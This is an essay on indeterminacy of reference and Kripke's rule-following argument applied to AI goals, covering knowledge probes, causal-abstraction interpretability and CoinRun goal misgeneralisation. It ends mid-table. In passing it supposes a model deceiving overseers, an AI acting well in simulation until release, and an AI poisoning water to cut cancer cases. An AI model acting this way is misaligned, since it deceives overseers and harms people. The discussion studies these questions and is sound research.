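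Even if observational words have fixed meanings, a theoretical sentence and its negation may each be compatible with the theory and with all the observations. Andreas (2020), in *Notes on Implicit Definitions and Truth-Value Semantics*, finds this point in Frank Ramsey's work of the 1920s. Andreas proposes to call a theoretical sentence true if it is true on every admissible interpretation, false if it is false on every one, and indeterminate otherwise. An interpretation is admissible if it makes the theory true and keeps the meanings of the observational words fixed. Suppose the agent has a second safe that nobody can open or scan, and the agent's theory implies nothing about what is inside. By this standard, "There is a diamond in the second safe" is indeterminate, although the safe either holds a diamond or doesn't.

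A goal needs a truth value in every possible situation, so we repeat the construction for each one. Let *T*(*w*) be the ideal theory the agent would reach in situation *w*, and suppose that *T*(*w*) always settles whether a diamond is in the first safe. For each *w*, we choose an interpretation on which *T*(*w*) is true in *w*. The goal is then satisfied in exactly those situations where the agent, after every test it could make, would accept that a diamond is in the first safe.

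A perfect forgery counts as success on this reading. Let *w* be a situation in which the safe holds a fake that no test could expose. The ordinary reading gives *u*(*w*) = 0 and the new one gives *u*(*w*) = 1, so if the fake is easier to make, the two readings can recommend different actions. A permutation never changes which action is recommended. The new reading is still more demanding than a reward for pictures of diamonds, because it excludes any trick that further tests would uncover. But it removes the distinction between having a diamond and having something that would pass for one forever, which most designers would want to keep.

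### "Just more theory"

One objection is that reference depends on more than fitting a theory. On a causal account, the agent's word "diamond" has the wrong causal connection to coins to refer to them. Putnam replied, as he did in the case of permutations, that this account is just more theory. If we add "Words refer to what causes their use in the right way" to the ideal theory, the enlarged theory will also have a model built from the world's objects. In that model, "causes" stands for some relation that makes the new sentence true.

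The standard reply, which Lewis and others gave, is that Putnam confuses a constraint on reference with a sentence that states it. According to the causal account, an interpretation is correct only if causation really connects the words to the things it assigns them. The interpretation on which "diamond" is true of the coin fails this condition. It makes the sentence about causation true, but only by reinterpreting "causes". Chalmers says that such a constraint fixes reference by being true, whether or not speakers accept a theory that states it.

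The reply is sound, but it shows only that a constraint outside the theory could fix reference, not which constraint does. Lewis himself thought that causation matters only because speakers take it to matter, so he turned to naturalness for the outside constraint.

Chalmers adds that Putnam's argument already depends on some outside constraint. It assumes that a speaker accepts certain sentences, and something must associate each word with the descriptions in them. Chalmers suggests that the word's role in inference may do this. Putnam's construction also keeps the ordinary meanings of "not" and "every". If use can settle what these words mean, it is hard to see why use, or some other fact outside the theory, could not help settle what "diamond" means.

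Sher objects to the argument's use of models. Alfred Tarski developed models to define logical consequence, which requires ignoring what words like "cat" refer to and varying their referents freely, so it is unsurprising that models fail to single out cats. Sher argues that a real theory of reference is already interpreted. Its users can borrow the word "cause" from other theories and later revise it in light of what they discover using all of these theories together. This is a fair account of human inquiry, where some words always have a meaning to begin with. But someone who asks what an AI's states refer to usually wants to know how any of them acquired a referent at all, and Sher grants that no theory can produce meaning from nothing.

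Andreas discusses a different objection, from the philosopher of science Hans Halvorson, who says that if the argument worked, any consistent theory would be as good as any other, which is absurd. Andreas answers that Putnam needs an absurd result, because he is trying to refute one of the assumptions that lead to it. Putnam dropped the realist assumption that a theory could be false even if the best possible evidence supported it. His critics kept that assumption and rejected the premise that only theory and observation settle reference. Anyone who wants a diamond maker's goal to exclude perfect forgeries has a reason to side with the critics.

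### A consistency test for knowledge

Researchers have proved results about neural networks that have the same form as Newman's objection. One of these results is about a method for finding out what a language model knows. Such a method would be useful when people cannot check a model's answers themselves or suspect that it is deceiving them.

The method comes from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Collin Burns and colleagues, and its name is contrast-consistent search. It relies on the idea that truth has a structure that few other features of a model's activations share: a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and one of them must be. The researchers turn each question *q* into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They record the model's internal activations for each text and train a probe, a small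 classifier that converts activations into a number between 0 and 1. If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the numbers for the "yes" and "no" texts, training minimises the sum over all questions of

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]².

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term discourages the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Training does not use labels for which answers are correct.

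Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any sorting of the questions into two groups, whether by truth, by length or by coin toss, passes this test perfectly. Let *h*(*q*) be 1 for the questions in one group and 0 for the rest, and set *p*⁺ = *h*(*q*) and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*(*q*). The first term is then (*h*(*q*) − *h*(*q*))², which is zero. The second is also zero, because one of the two numbers is always 0. A second theorem shows that any probe can be changed to match any sorting exactly, without changing its score on a slightly corrected version of the test. The change replaces both of the probe's numbers by 1 minus themselves wherever its answer disagrees with the sorting.

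The theorems show that such probes exist, but training might never find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, the language model Chinchilla read film reviews, and the probe was supposed to classify each review as positive or negative. The researchers ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the 50 training runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values, produced a probe that separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two standard methods that don't use consistency, one of them simple clustering, also picked up the random words.

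In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned that a character called Alice thought the film review was positive, or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another version, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes reproduced her wrong answers on texts about companies, but did well on other topics. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not track Alice's opinion at all. In the film review experiment, a probe that only checked whether two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" matched would have given the same results.

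Prominence, the extent to which a feature stood out in the activations, determined which of the many features that passed the test was selected. A prominent feature need not correspond to truth. A stricter test might exclude "Banana", since truth has more structure than consistency with negation. But Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many people, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

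### Matching networks to algorithms

Other researchers try to identify the steps by which a network reaches its answers. They propose an algorithm, look for parts of the network that play the role of its variables, and test the proposal by intervening on those parts. Suppose the algorithm checks whether two shapes match, then whether two faces match, and finally whether the two results agree. Researchers run the network on one input, replace the value of the part that supposedly records whether the shapes match with its value from a second input, and see whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The theory behind this test is called causal abstraction.

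A single neuron seldom records one variable, so researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible rule that re-describes a layer's activations in new coordinates, and then swap some of the coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be as complicated as one likes. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs the task, given four further assumptions:

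- there are no more possible inputs than there are whole numbers;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- from every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The assumptions suggest why the result holds. If every input produces a distinct activation pattern in a layer, an unrestricted map can treat that pattern as a label for the whole input. And if every output has some activation pattern that produces it, the map can ensure that each swap results in a pattern that produces the output the algorithm calls for. Newman did much the same when he collected whichever pairs made up the relation he needed, but here the inputs and outputs keep their ordinary meanings and only the stages in between can be reinterpreted.

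The theorem covers only networks that already perform the task, but the experiments also tested networks that don't. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible, non-linear maps on Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The two smallest models never learned to do this, yet the maps matched them to an algorithm that does. The match was perfect even for untrained models with random weights. On another task, comparing two pairs of items, a small untrained network reached over 80% agreement. But one of the three algorithms for that task stayed near 50% with every kind of map, and a map for the name task failed when the names in the test sentences differed from those in training.

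In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, a developer of the method, and the philosophers Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They treat it as a stronger version of an old worry, also Putnam's, that a system as simple as a rock implements every computation. They are willing to say that the network implements every such algorithm in a minimal sense, because a successful map gives perfect control over the network's output, but they deny that every implementation explains what the network does. They argue that a good explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs. For example, if a child compares shapes and faces by the algorithm above, the child should also be able to compare arrows that point up or down. They also stress how hard the contrived maps were to learn, although Sutter's experiments support this for only one of the three comparison algorithms.

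Geiger and colleagues' account also explains why a perfect fit between an algorithm and a network can be a bad sign. Suppose a network follows the comparison algorithm except on one pair of shapes, which it wrongly treats as matching. A rigged algorithm with an exception for that pair fits the network better. But if the rigged algorithm determines what the network's states mean, the network has made no mistake about the shapes. Similarly, Putnam's ideal theory cannot be false, because the interpretation is chosen to make it true. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we may have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. If the simpler algorithm is correct and not just convenient for us, we still need to explain what makes it correct.

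Requiring a map to generalise excludes many contrived maps, including the one that failed on new names, but it cannot exclude candidates that agree on every input. For example, a map that finds "diamond" in a network will do as well on new photographs as one that finds "momentary stage of a diamond".

### Whether simpler maps are enough

Many interpretability researchers allow only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the space of activations but cannot bend it. This restriction rules out the maps in the proof. In the name task, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after the model was trained.

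However, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also find a variable that the network does not use. Suppose one direction in the space of activations separates sentences about men from sentences about women, while an unrelated direction pushes the next verb towards singular or plural. A linear map can join the two. Swapping in the value from a sentence about a woman then makes the next verb plural, as if the network followed a rule that women take plural verbs. They prove that such a map exists whenever the first direction separates the two groups cleanly enough, relative to how far the activations lie from the point where the output changes.

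The researchers found a map of this kind for the absurd grammatical rule in a Pythia model, and another in Llama 3.1, a larger language model, for a more plausible variable: whether to carry the one in two-digit addition. When asked for 27 plus 64, the model answered 81 instead of 91 after the swap, as it should if the map had found the carry. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions the map used, accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about the same as the 99.12% average after deleting two random dimensions. The model apparently did not need those dimensions to add, though networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts. For a rule the model does follow, that plural subjects take plural verbs, the direction that separated the inputs was not at right angles to the one that changed the output.

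A limit on the complexity of maps is therefore not enough. The map must also pick out something that the network uses when nobody is intervening. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related formal point that a network and an algorithm can agree under all corresponding interventions without the agreement showing where each variable is in the network. An inspector looking for an agent's goal could be misled, because swapping a supposed "diamond" variable may redirect the agent's digging even if the agent never uses that variable when it plans.

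These theorems don't show that a network's states lack determinate content. They concern what follows from a pattern of activations, inputs and outputs when almost any map is allowed, and a theory of content can appeal to other facts. For example, *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) argues that a language model's words may inherit reference from the history of its training text, even if nothing inside the model records that history.

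If history does matter, two agents with the same weights could have different goals. Suppose one learned from diamonds and the other from glass replicas, and by coincidence training left them with identical networks. Every map that works for one works for the other. A causal theorist may say that the first agent's goal is about diamonds and the second's is about replicas. Yet in the same workshop they would make the same stones, so at least one of them would fail to make what its goal refers to.

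## Kripke's rule-following argument and finite training

A term's history can settle what it refers to only if that history favours one candidate over the others. Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that a speaker's history of use never does this, and that no other fact about the speaker does either. Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules suggested the argument to Kripke, who did not claim that Wittgenstein would have accepted his version. Unlike Quine, Kripke did not limit the evidence to behaviour. His sceptic may consult everything in the speaker's mind as well as everything the speaker has done.

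### Plus and quus

Suppose that a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57;
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

The sceptic says that since 68 quus 57 is 5, she should have answered 5 if she wanted to go on using "plus" as before. The sceptic agrees that 68 and 57 make 125, and that her memory is perfect, but questions which function her word "plus" stood for. Every sum she has done fits both addition and quaddition.

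She might reply that she learned a method rather than a list of answers. To add two numbers, she makes a heap of marbles for each, combines the heaps and counts the result. But she has also used "count" only finitely many times. Perhaps she meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the combined heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. Any further instruction she cites will consist of words that she has also used only finitely many times.

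The problem also arises outside arithmetic. Reiland's survey of recent work, *Rule-Following II*, repeats Kripke's example of a "tabair", which is a table anywhere except at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or a chair found there. If someone has never been to the Eiffel Tower, everything they have applied "table" to is both a table and a tabair. We can construct a similar alternative to the goal term "diamond" by defining a "diaby" as a diamond on Earth or a ruby on the Moon.

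The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* divides the sceptic's challenge into two demands. An answer must cite a fact that makes plus, and not quus, the function she meant. It must also show why 125 is the answer she ought to give, given that fact. Kripke considers about ten candidates and rejects them all. One is that plus is the simpler hypothesis. He replies that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about what she meant, but that it cannot tell us what fact they are hypotheses about. (Lewis's answer, that plus is the more natural candidate, makes something like simplicity part of the fact itself.)

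Training data, like the woman's past sums, can fit both plus and quus. If we train a network on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 56, plus and quus give the same answer to all 57 × 57 = 3,249 examples, so a network that computed either function would get a perfect score. But a trained network also has weights, which determine how it will respond to 68 + 57.

### Dispositions

The corresponding answer for the woman is that she meant plus because she was disposed to give the sum, even in cases that had never come up. If someone had asked her for 68 + 57 a year ago, she would have said 125. Philosophers have discussed this answer more than any other, and Kripke raised three objections to it.

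Kripke's finitude objection is that some numbers are so long that a person would die before she finished reading them. She has no disposition to add those numbers, so the sceptic can redefine quus to agree with plus on all the sums she could manage and to give 5 for the rest. Simon Blackburn replied that dispositions are often infinite in scope. A fragile glass, for example, would break in any of indefinitely many circumstances. According to Reiland, Paul Boghossian answered in a 2015 paper that dispositions in general may be infinite, but a person's disposition to give sums isn't, because it depends on finite mental powers.

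The error objection starts from people who are disposed to give wrong answers because they forget to carry when they add certain numbers. Lawson (2025), in *Kripkenstein’s Monster*, quotes Kripke's comment that we say such people mean addition and have made a mistake. If their dispositions determined which function they meant, they would mean some other function, and their answers would be correct.

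The normativity objection is that a disposition determines only what she will answer, whereas what she means by "plus" determines what she should answer. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, considers the normativity of meaning a new name for the familiar fact that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use. He finds it much harder to decide whether dispositional theories fail for this reason. He concludes that there are facts about meaning but that we cannot reduce them to facts of another kind. That may be true, but it doesn't help an inspector decide what to look for in a machine.

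Reiland argues that the force of the normativity objection depends on what we are trying to explain. Using a word is normally an intentional act, and a speaker's grasp of the word's meaning guides her and gives her a reason for her answer, which a disposition cannot do. But the mental representations that make intentional action possible cannot themselves all result from intentional acts, so nothing has to guide the mind in producing them. The requirement of guidance also does not apply to an internal state that steers a machine's digging, because the state need not justify anything to the machine. It must still be able to misrepresent something.

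Jared Warren (2020) has tried to meet that demand. As Reiland reports, Warren holds that the content of a mental symbol for tables depends on a general and stable disposition to apply the symbol to tables. The disposition is general if it shows itself in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, where nothing interferes with the working of the mind. It is stable if checking and rechecking gives the same result. People who forget to carry when adding would presumably notice if they checked, so their slips do not count. To deal with finitude, Warren builds complex dispositions out of simple ones.

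Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu object to Warren by asking how to define normal situations so that the symbol means table and not tabair, without already using facts about meaning. Andrea Guardo asks why the dispositions that remain after we set mistakes aside should determine content, when the wider set that includes mistakes is just as real.

### A network's outputs and its errors

A language model's weights fix the probability of each possible output for any text that fits into the model's input, which answers part of the sceptic's challenge. If a network trained on the 3,249 small sums outputs 125 for 68 + 57, it does not compute quus. The sceptic can still describe a function that differs from plus only for numbers too long to fit into the input. This remaining indeterminacy is harmless for goals, because two goals that differ only on inputs an agent can never receive will never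 lead it to act differently.

Errors are harder to deal with. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) report that models they tested on addition were nearly perfect for numbers up to the longest in their training data, but accuracy collapsed beyond that length. Many of the remedies they tried extended the range, but none removed the collapse. We can describe such a model as adding but making mistakes with long numbers, or as faultlessly computing a function resembling quus, and both descriptions fit every output.

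Barman and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned the rule, and that success on a finite benchmark cannot show that a model has learned it. The second claim is right, but the collapse does little to support Kripke's argument, which would apply equally to a model that never made a mistake. The collapse is better evidence about whether the model has a procedure that works at any length.

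They also tested this more directly by giving models an explicit rule for adding column by column and asking them to write down every step. Each step combines one digit from each number with a carry of 0 or 1, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible steps. A system that reliably performed all 200, and reliably carried results from one step to the next, could add numbers of any length. This is the kind of complex disposition that Warren needs.

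The best of the models, Qwen3-32B, got 90% of sums right with five-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. If it had followed the rule with a small, constant chance of slipping at each step, a score of 90% over five steps would have become 0.9⁷, or about 48%, over 35. Its actual score isn't far below that of such a fallible adder, but it apparently reached most of its correct five-digit sums in some other way, since only 24 of the 90 came with a correct record of the steps. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0%, whereas a constant chance of slipping would have left it at about 25%.

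Warren's test for mistakes applies quite naturally to a language model. We can ask the same question many times and treat answers that do not recur as slips. But this test misses a wrong answer that the model gives to a long sum every time. To call that answer a mistake, we have to count long numbers as abnormal for the model. If we count them as normal, the model's stable disposition is to compute something other than plus. A damaged chip is clearly interference, but nothing in the weights labels 20-digit numbers as normal or abnormal.

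### How networks add

Knowing how a network reaches its answers might show which outputs are errors. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small network that had learned addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually answered the others correctly too.

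They found that it treats each number as an angle. For a frequency *k*, it represents *a* by the cosine and sine of 2π*ka*/113, and does the same for *b*. It multiplies these values together in a way that gives the cosine and sine of the combined angle, using the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. Each possible answer *c* then gets a score that is roughly the sum, over a few frequencies, of

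cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113).

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

This explains why the network does well on pairs it has never seen. A network that computed a clock version of quus would need an extra mechanism to detect large numbers and change the answer, and this one has none. If stray values in its weights caused a wrong answer for one pair, we could also say which computation it had departed from.

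Kripke's objection about a machine that embodies the addition function applies here. Real machines have gears that slip and wires that melt, and whether a slip is a malfunction depends on what the designer intended. Another designer might have wanted that slip. Nobody designed the network's rotations, so we cannot appeal to a designer's plan. We could say that the simple method is the network's real procedure and the stray values are noise, but the sceptic can reply that the stray values are part of the procedure. Geiger and colleagues faced the same choice between a simple algorithm and a rigged one that fits better.

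*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2025) found that several language models do arithmetic using many separate neurons, each of which follows a rough heuristic. For example, one neuron might respond when the result falls within a certain range and raise the scores of the answers in that range. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in 2025, traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the approximate size of the sum, another works out that it must end in 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

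So the rule that a model states may not be the procedure it uses. If that procedure is a collection of rough heuristics, the same heuristics produce both right and wrong answers, so there may be no single method that a wrong answer departs from. Studying the mechanism still helps predict what a model will do with new inputs, which is often the more urgent question for a designer.

### The community's answer

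In his solution, Kripke accepts that no fact about the woman makes it true that she means plus, and asks instead when we are entitled to say that she does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we may say it if we observe, in enough cases, that her use of the word agrees with ours. If she answers 5, we correct her, and if she goes on giving such answers, we stop saying that she means plus. It therefore makes sense to say that someone means something by a word only if she belongs to a community that can check and correct her use of it.

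Kripke does not define the right answer as whatever the community would say. Communities also have finite powers and share some mistakes, so such a definition would face the same objections as one based on an individual's dispositions. Kripke avoids these objections by not offering a definition, but as a result his account tells us when people may say that someone means plus, not what would make it true.

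By this standard we could say that a network means plus by "+" as long as it gives our answers. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues instead that a machine can match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a place in a practice where others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. But people do evaluate and correct language models, and developers retrain them in response. If the difference is that a machine cannot take part in giving reasons, that claim needs support. Barman and colleagues draw a more careful contrast between a speaker, whom the community goes on correcting, and a model under test, which faces only a benchmark that records past judgements about a fixed set of cases.

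Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, argue that rule-following is at the core of the alignment problem. An instruction never fully determines how to apply it. People mostly apply instructions the same way because they have had similar training and live in the same societies. An AI told to reduce the number of people with cancer might do so by poisoning the water supply. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya recommend that a machine's training control for the social and psychological factors that make people apply rules alike. They also think alignment should be about performance, not about whether a machine shares our values or has the right inner goals.

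They are right that adding more words to the instruction cannot rule out every perverse reading. Their emphasis on performance is less convincing, because we can only observe past performance. In their example, the AI recognises that it is in a simulation and behaves well until its release. Until then it would agree with the community in every case, so we would be entitled to say that it meant what we meant. To find out that it will behave differently later, we need evidence about its internal workings.

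Seo and Thorson argue in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs* that we can write rules as computations, but that only a language community can judge whether someone is following them, and that for ethical rules there may be no agreed community. Almost everyone gives the same answer to 68 + 57, but people disagree about whether restraining someone or yelling at them is violent, and a rule against violence does not settle the question. Kripke's solution therefore works best for arithmetic and helps less with a goal such as human welfare.

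### CoinRun

Quus is a philosopher's invention, but agents that learn from rewards regularly face much less contrived alternatives that are just as compatible with their training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

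Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. A computer generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising them. During training, however, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Rewarding the agent for getting to the end would therefore have given the same reward for any behaviour as rewarding it for getting the coin, so the reward could not favour one goal over the other. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

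Success rates alone can hide this. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the new levels. That was only slightly more often than a program that moved or jumped to the right at random, which got it in 55.50% because the coin was often in the way. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

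Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and that more variation reduced it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it throughout the level.

Other tasks needed more variety. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could be, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Following colour and following shape had earned the same reward in training, so something about how the network learns must have favoured colour.

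*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines training as ambiguous between two goals if they have the same set of best strategies in every version of the environment used in training. It proves that such training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new environments, but it does not give the probability of this happening.

A remedy has to work even when the training levels that separate the goals are very rare. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.1% of the available reward on average, so training for the highest average reward may never correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training the agent to minimize its largest expected regret, where regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent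 gets. An agent that misses the coin in the rare levels has the highest possible regret there, so training concentrates on those levels.

The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, although they did not always find the strategies the theorem describes. The method can work only if the designers' system can generate a level that separates the goals. If every level it can produce has the coin at the end, both goals give the same regret on all of them.

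Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked for the company Aligned AI, used human judgement instead. Their proprietary algorithm compared the training levels with 50 new ones that carried no reward information, and produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for. A person then looked at one picture for each hypothesis and chose the one with the coin. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. One choice was enough because the algorithm had already reduced the possibilities to two. A sceptic could add any number of others, and we would need a reason to ignore them.

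### Ambiguous data and indeterminate goals

The trained CoinRun agent may have had a determinate goal even though its training data allowed two. Langosco and colleagues considered a third, that the agent had learned to go to the wall, and tested this with a wall the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. The training data were compatible with going to the coin, going to the wall and going right, but a test of the trained agent distinguished between them.

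But the agent's two parts had learned different things. The actor, which chooses the moves, had learned to go right. The critic, which estimates how much reward to expect and so shapes the actor during training, gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. Once training is over, only the actor affects the agent's behaviour, so it is the part to examine when predicting that behaviour. If training continued, the critic would matter too. The phrase "the agent's goal" is therefore ambiguous, although there are definite facts about each part.

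Another question is whether the system has a goal at all. *Pragmatist Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of someone who is quiet in a cemetery, who may be following a rule of reverence or may just have a sore throat. Similarly, "go right" may describe how the system moves without being something it represents. Langosco and colleagues suggest calling behaviour goal-directed if it is more probable assuming the system is pursuing some reward than assuming it is an unoptimised device. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a system that went to the wrong place was an agent, but only 0.07 for one that got stuck. The researchers acknowledge that the test requires a prior probability for each possible goal, and that useful priors are generally hard to define.

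Kripke's error objection has little force against the original CoinRun agent. Neither the agent's movements nor its critic's estimates respond much to the coin, so saying that it wants the coin and makes a mistake whenever the coin is not at the end explains nothing about it. The objection is stronger for an agent whose training was slightly more varied. Suppose it collects misplaced coins in nine levels out of ten and runs past them in the tenth. It may want coins and sometimes fail to get them, or it may want something that only usually involves coins and have succeeded every time. By the designers' standard, the tenth level is a failure. Further tests may show what makes the agent run past the coin, and examining the network may show how, but the sceptic will ask what makes this a failure by the agent's own standard.

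## Inferring an agent's desires from its behaviour

Suppose again that an agent collects nine misplaced coins out of ten and runs past the tenth. To call this a failure, we have to say both what the agent wants and how it falls short of getting it, but its behaviour shows only the combined result of the two. David Lewis's general account of what makes one such description correct is that an agent believes and desires whatever the best overall interpretation attributes to it.

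### Radical interpretation

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, the state of each particle in his body and how he would behave in other circumstances. This person doesn't yet know what Karl believes, wants or means. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine these things, rather than how we find them out.

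He answered that common sense contains a theory of persons, and that an interpretation is correct if it fits that theory's principles well enough. Two of the six principles he listed bear on desires. The rationalization principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does, so that each action has the highest expected value among those open to him. The principle of charity requires us to see Karl as believing and wanting what he ought to, given the life he has led. We are to assume that we would have formed roughly his beliefs from his evidence, and that his basic values are roughly ours, apart from the effects of training, such as a taste for raw eel.

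The other principles mostly concern language. Lewis preferred to settle Karl's attitudes first, treating speech as one more kind of behaviour, and then use them to work out what Karl's words mean. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* calls this order "headfirst". If we apply it to a language model, an interpretation has to explain the output "I want to help", and we can't simply take that output as a report of what the model wants.

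Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy would remain. Quine's examples had convinced him that the truth conditions of sentences do not settle what their parts mean. He also thought several interpretations might imperfectly fit someone with confused desires, such as a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could fit someone perfectly and still differ about what that person believes or wants. If anyone proved that the known principles allowed this, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles. He called this a credo and gave no argument for it.

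Charity is awkward to apply to an AI because it assumes that the AI's basic values resemble ours, which is what an inspector wants to find out. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis conceded that he had stated the problem too individualistically, by considering Karl, the agent being interpreted, apart from others of his kind. It is unclear whether an AI's kind consists of copies with the same weights, models with similar training, or some wider class.

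### Offsetting beliefs against desires

Nine years later, Lewis himself supplied a proof of the sort he had challenged others to give, directed at rationalization without charity. It appears in his *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). A small example shows how it works. A machine can press a button or stay idle. Pressing the button drops a stone into a vault that nobody can ever open or scan, and staying idle has a value of 0. Here are two interpretations of the machine, with the probabilities it assigns if it presses the button:

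| | Diamond in the vault | Ruby in the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation A | probability 0.9, value 10 | probability 0.1, value −10 |
| Interpretation B | probability 0.1, value −10 | probability 0.9, value 10 |

Under both interpretations, the expected value of pressing is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, so the machine presses. It wants and expects a diamond in the vault under A, and a ruby under B. If the vault had a window and a hatch, the machine might see a ruby and throw it out, which would fit A and not B. Without them, the machine will never do anything that favours either interpretation.

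Lewis's proof generalises this. Call two possible worlds equivalent if the agent has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. The expected value of an action depends only on the total probability of each class of equivalent worlds and its probability-weighted average value. We can therefore swap the probabilities and values of two equivalent worlds without changing what the agent has reason to do. Any ordinary world is equivalent to one in which everything the agent never observes is horrible. So for every sensible interpretation, there is another that fits equally well, on which the agent wants the unobserved part of the world to be horrible. Lewis admitted that his model of interpretation was drastically simplified, but conjectured that a more realistic one would allow the same kind of swap.

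The exchange doesn't change the agent's behaviour, but it changes what would satisfy the agent's goal. This matters for a goal such as human welfare, because no single system observes most human lives. It also matters if someone copies the desires without the beliefs. A second machine that had B's desires, but knew that the button usually produces diamonds, would expect −8 from pressing it and stay idle.

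Lewis concluded that content needs a further constraint, which he made part of the principle of charity. We should presume that people want things like a long life, rather than a life that is long if they were born on any day but Monday and lasts an even number of weeks if they were born on a Monday. The second desire is a worse candidate because it involves a less natural property, which means roughly that sharing the property does not make things really similar.

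Naturalness can exclude such gerrymandered desires, but it is hard to see how it could exclude simple nasty ones. Wanting there to be no diamonds seems about as natural as wanting there to be many. To rule out nasty desires, Lewis relied on the rest of charity, which presumes that the agent has reasonable values, but we cannot take that for granted with an AI.

### Planners and rewards

Lewis's proof keeps the agent rational and varies its beliefs and desires. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, let the agent's rationality vary too. They describe an agent by a reward function *R*, which scores how good each action is in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's reasoning, including its biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the observed behaviour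 π if *p*(*R*) = π.

A hypothetical sorting machine keeps colourless diamonds but discards rubies and yellow diamonds. A natural description is that it wants to keep diamonds and no other stones, and mistakes the yellow ones for something else. The following pairs of desires and beliefs fit its behaviour just as well.

| Planner | Reward | Discarding a yellow diamond is |
|---|---|---|
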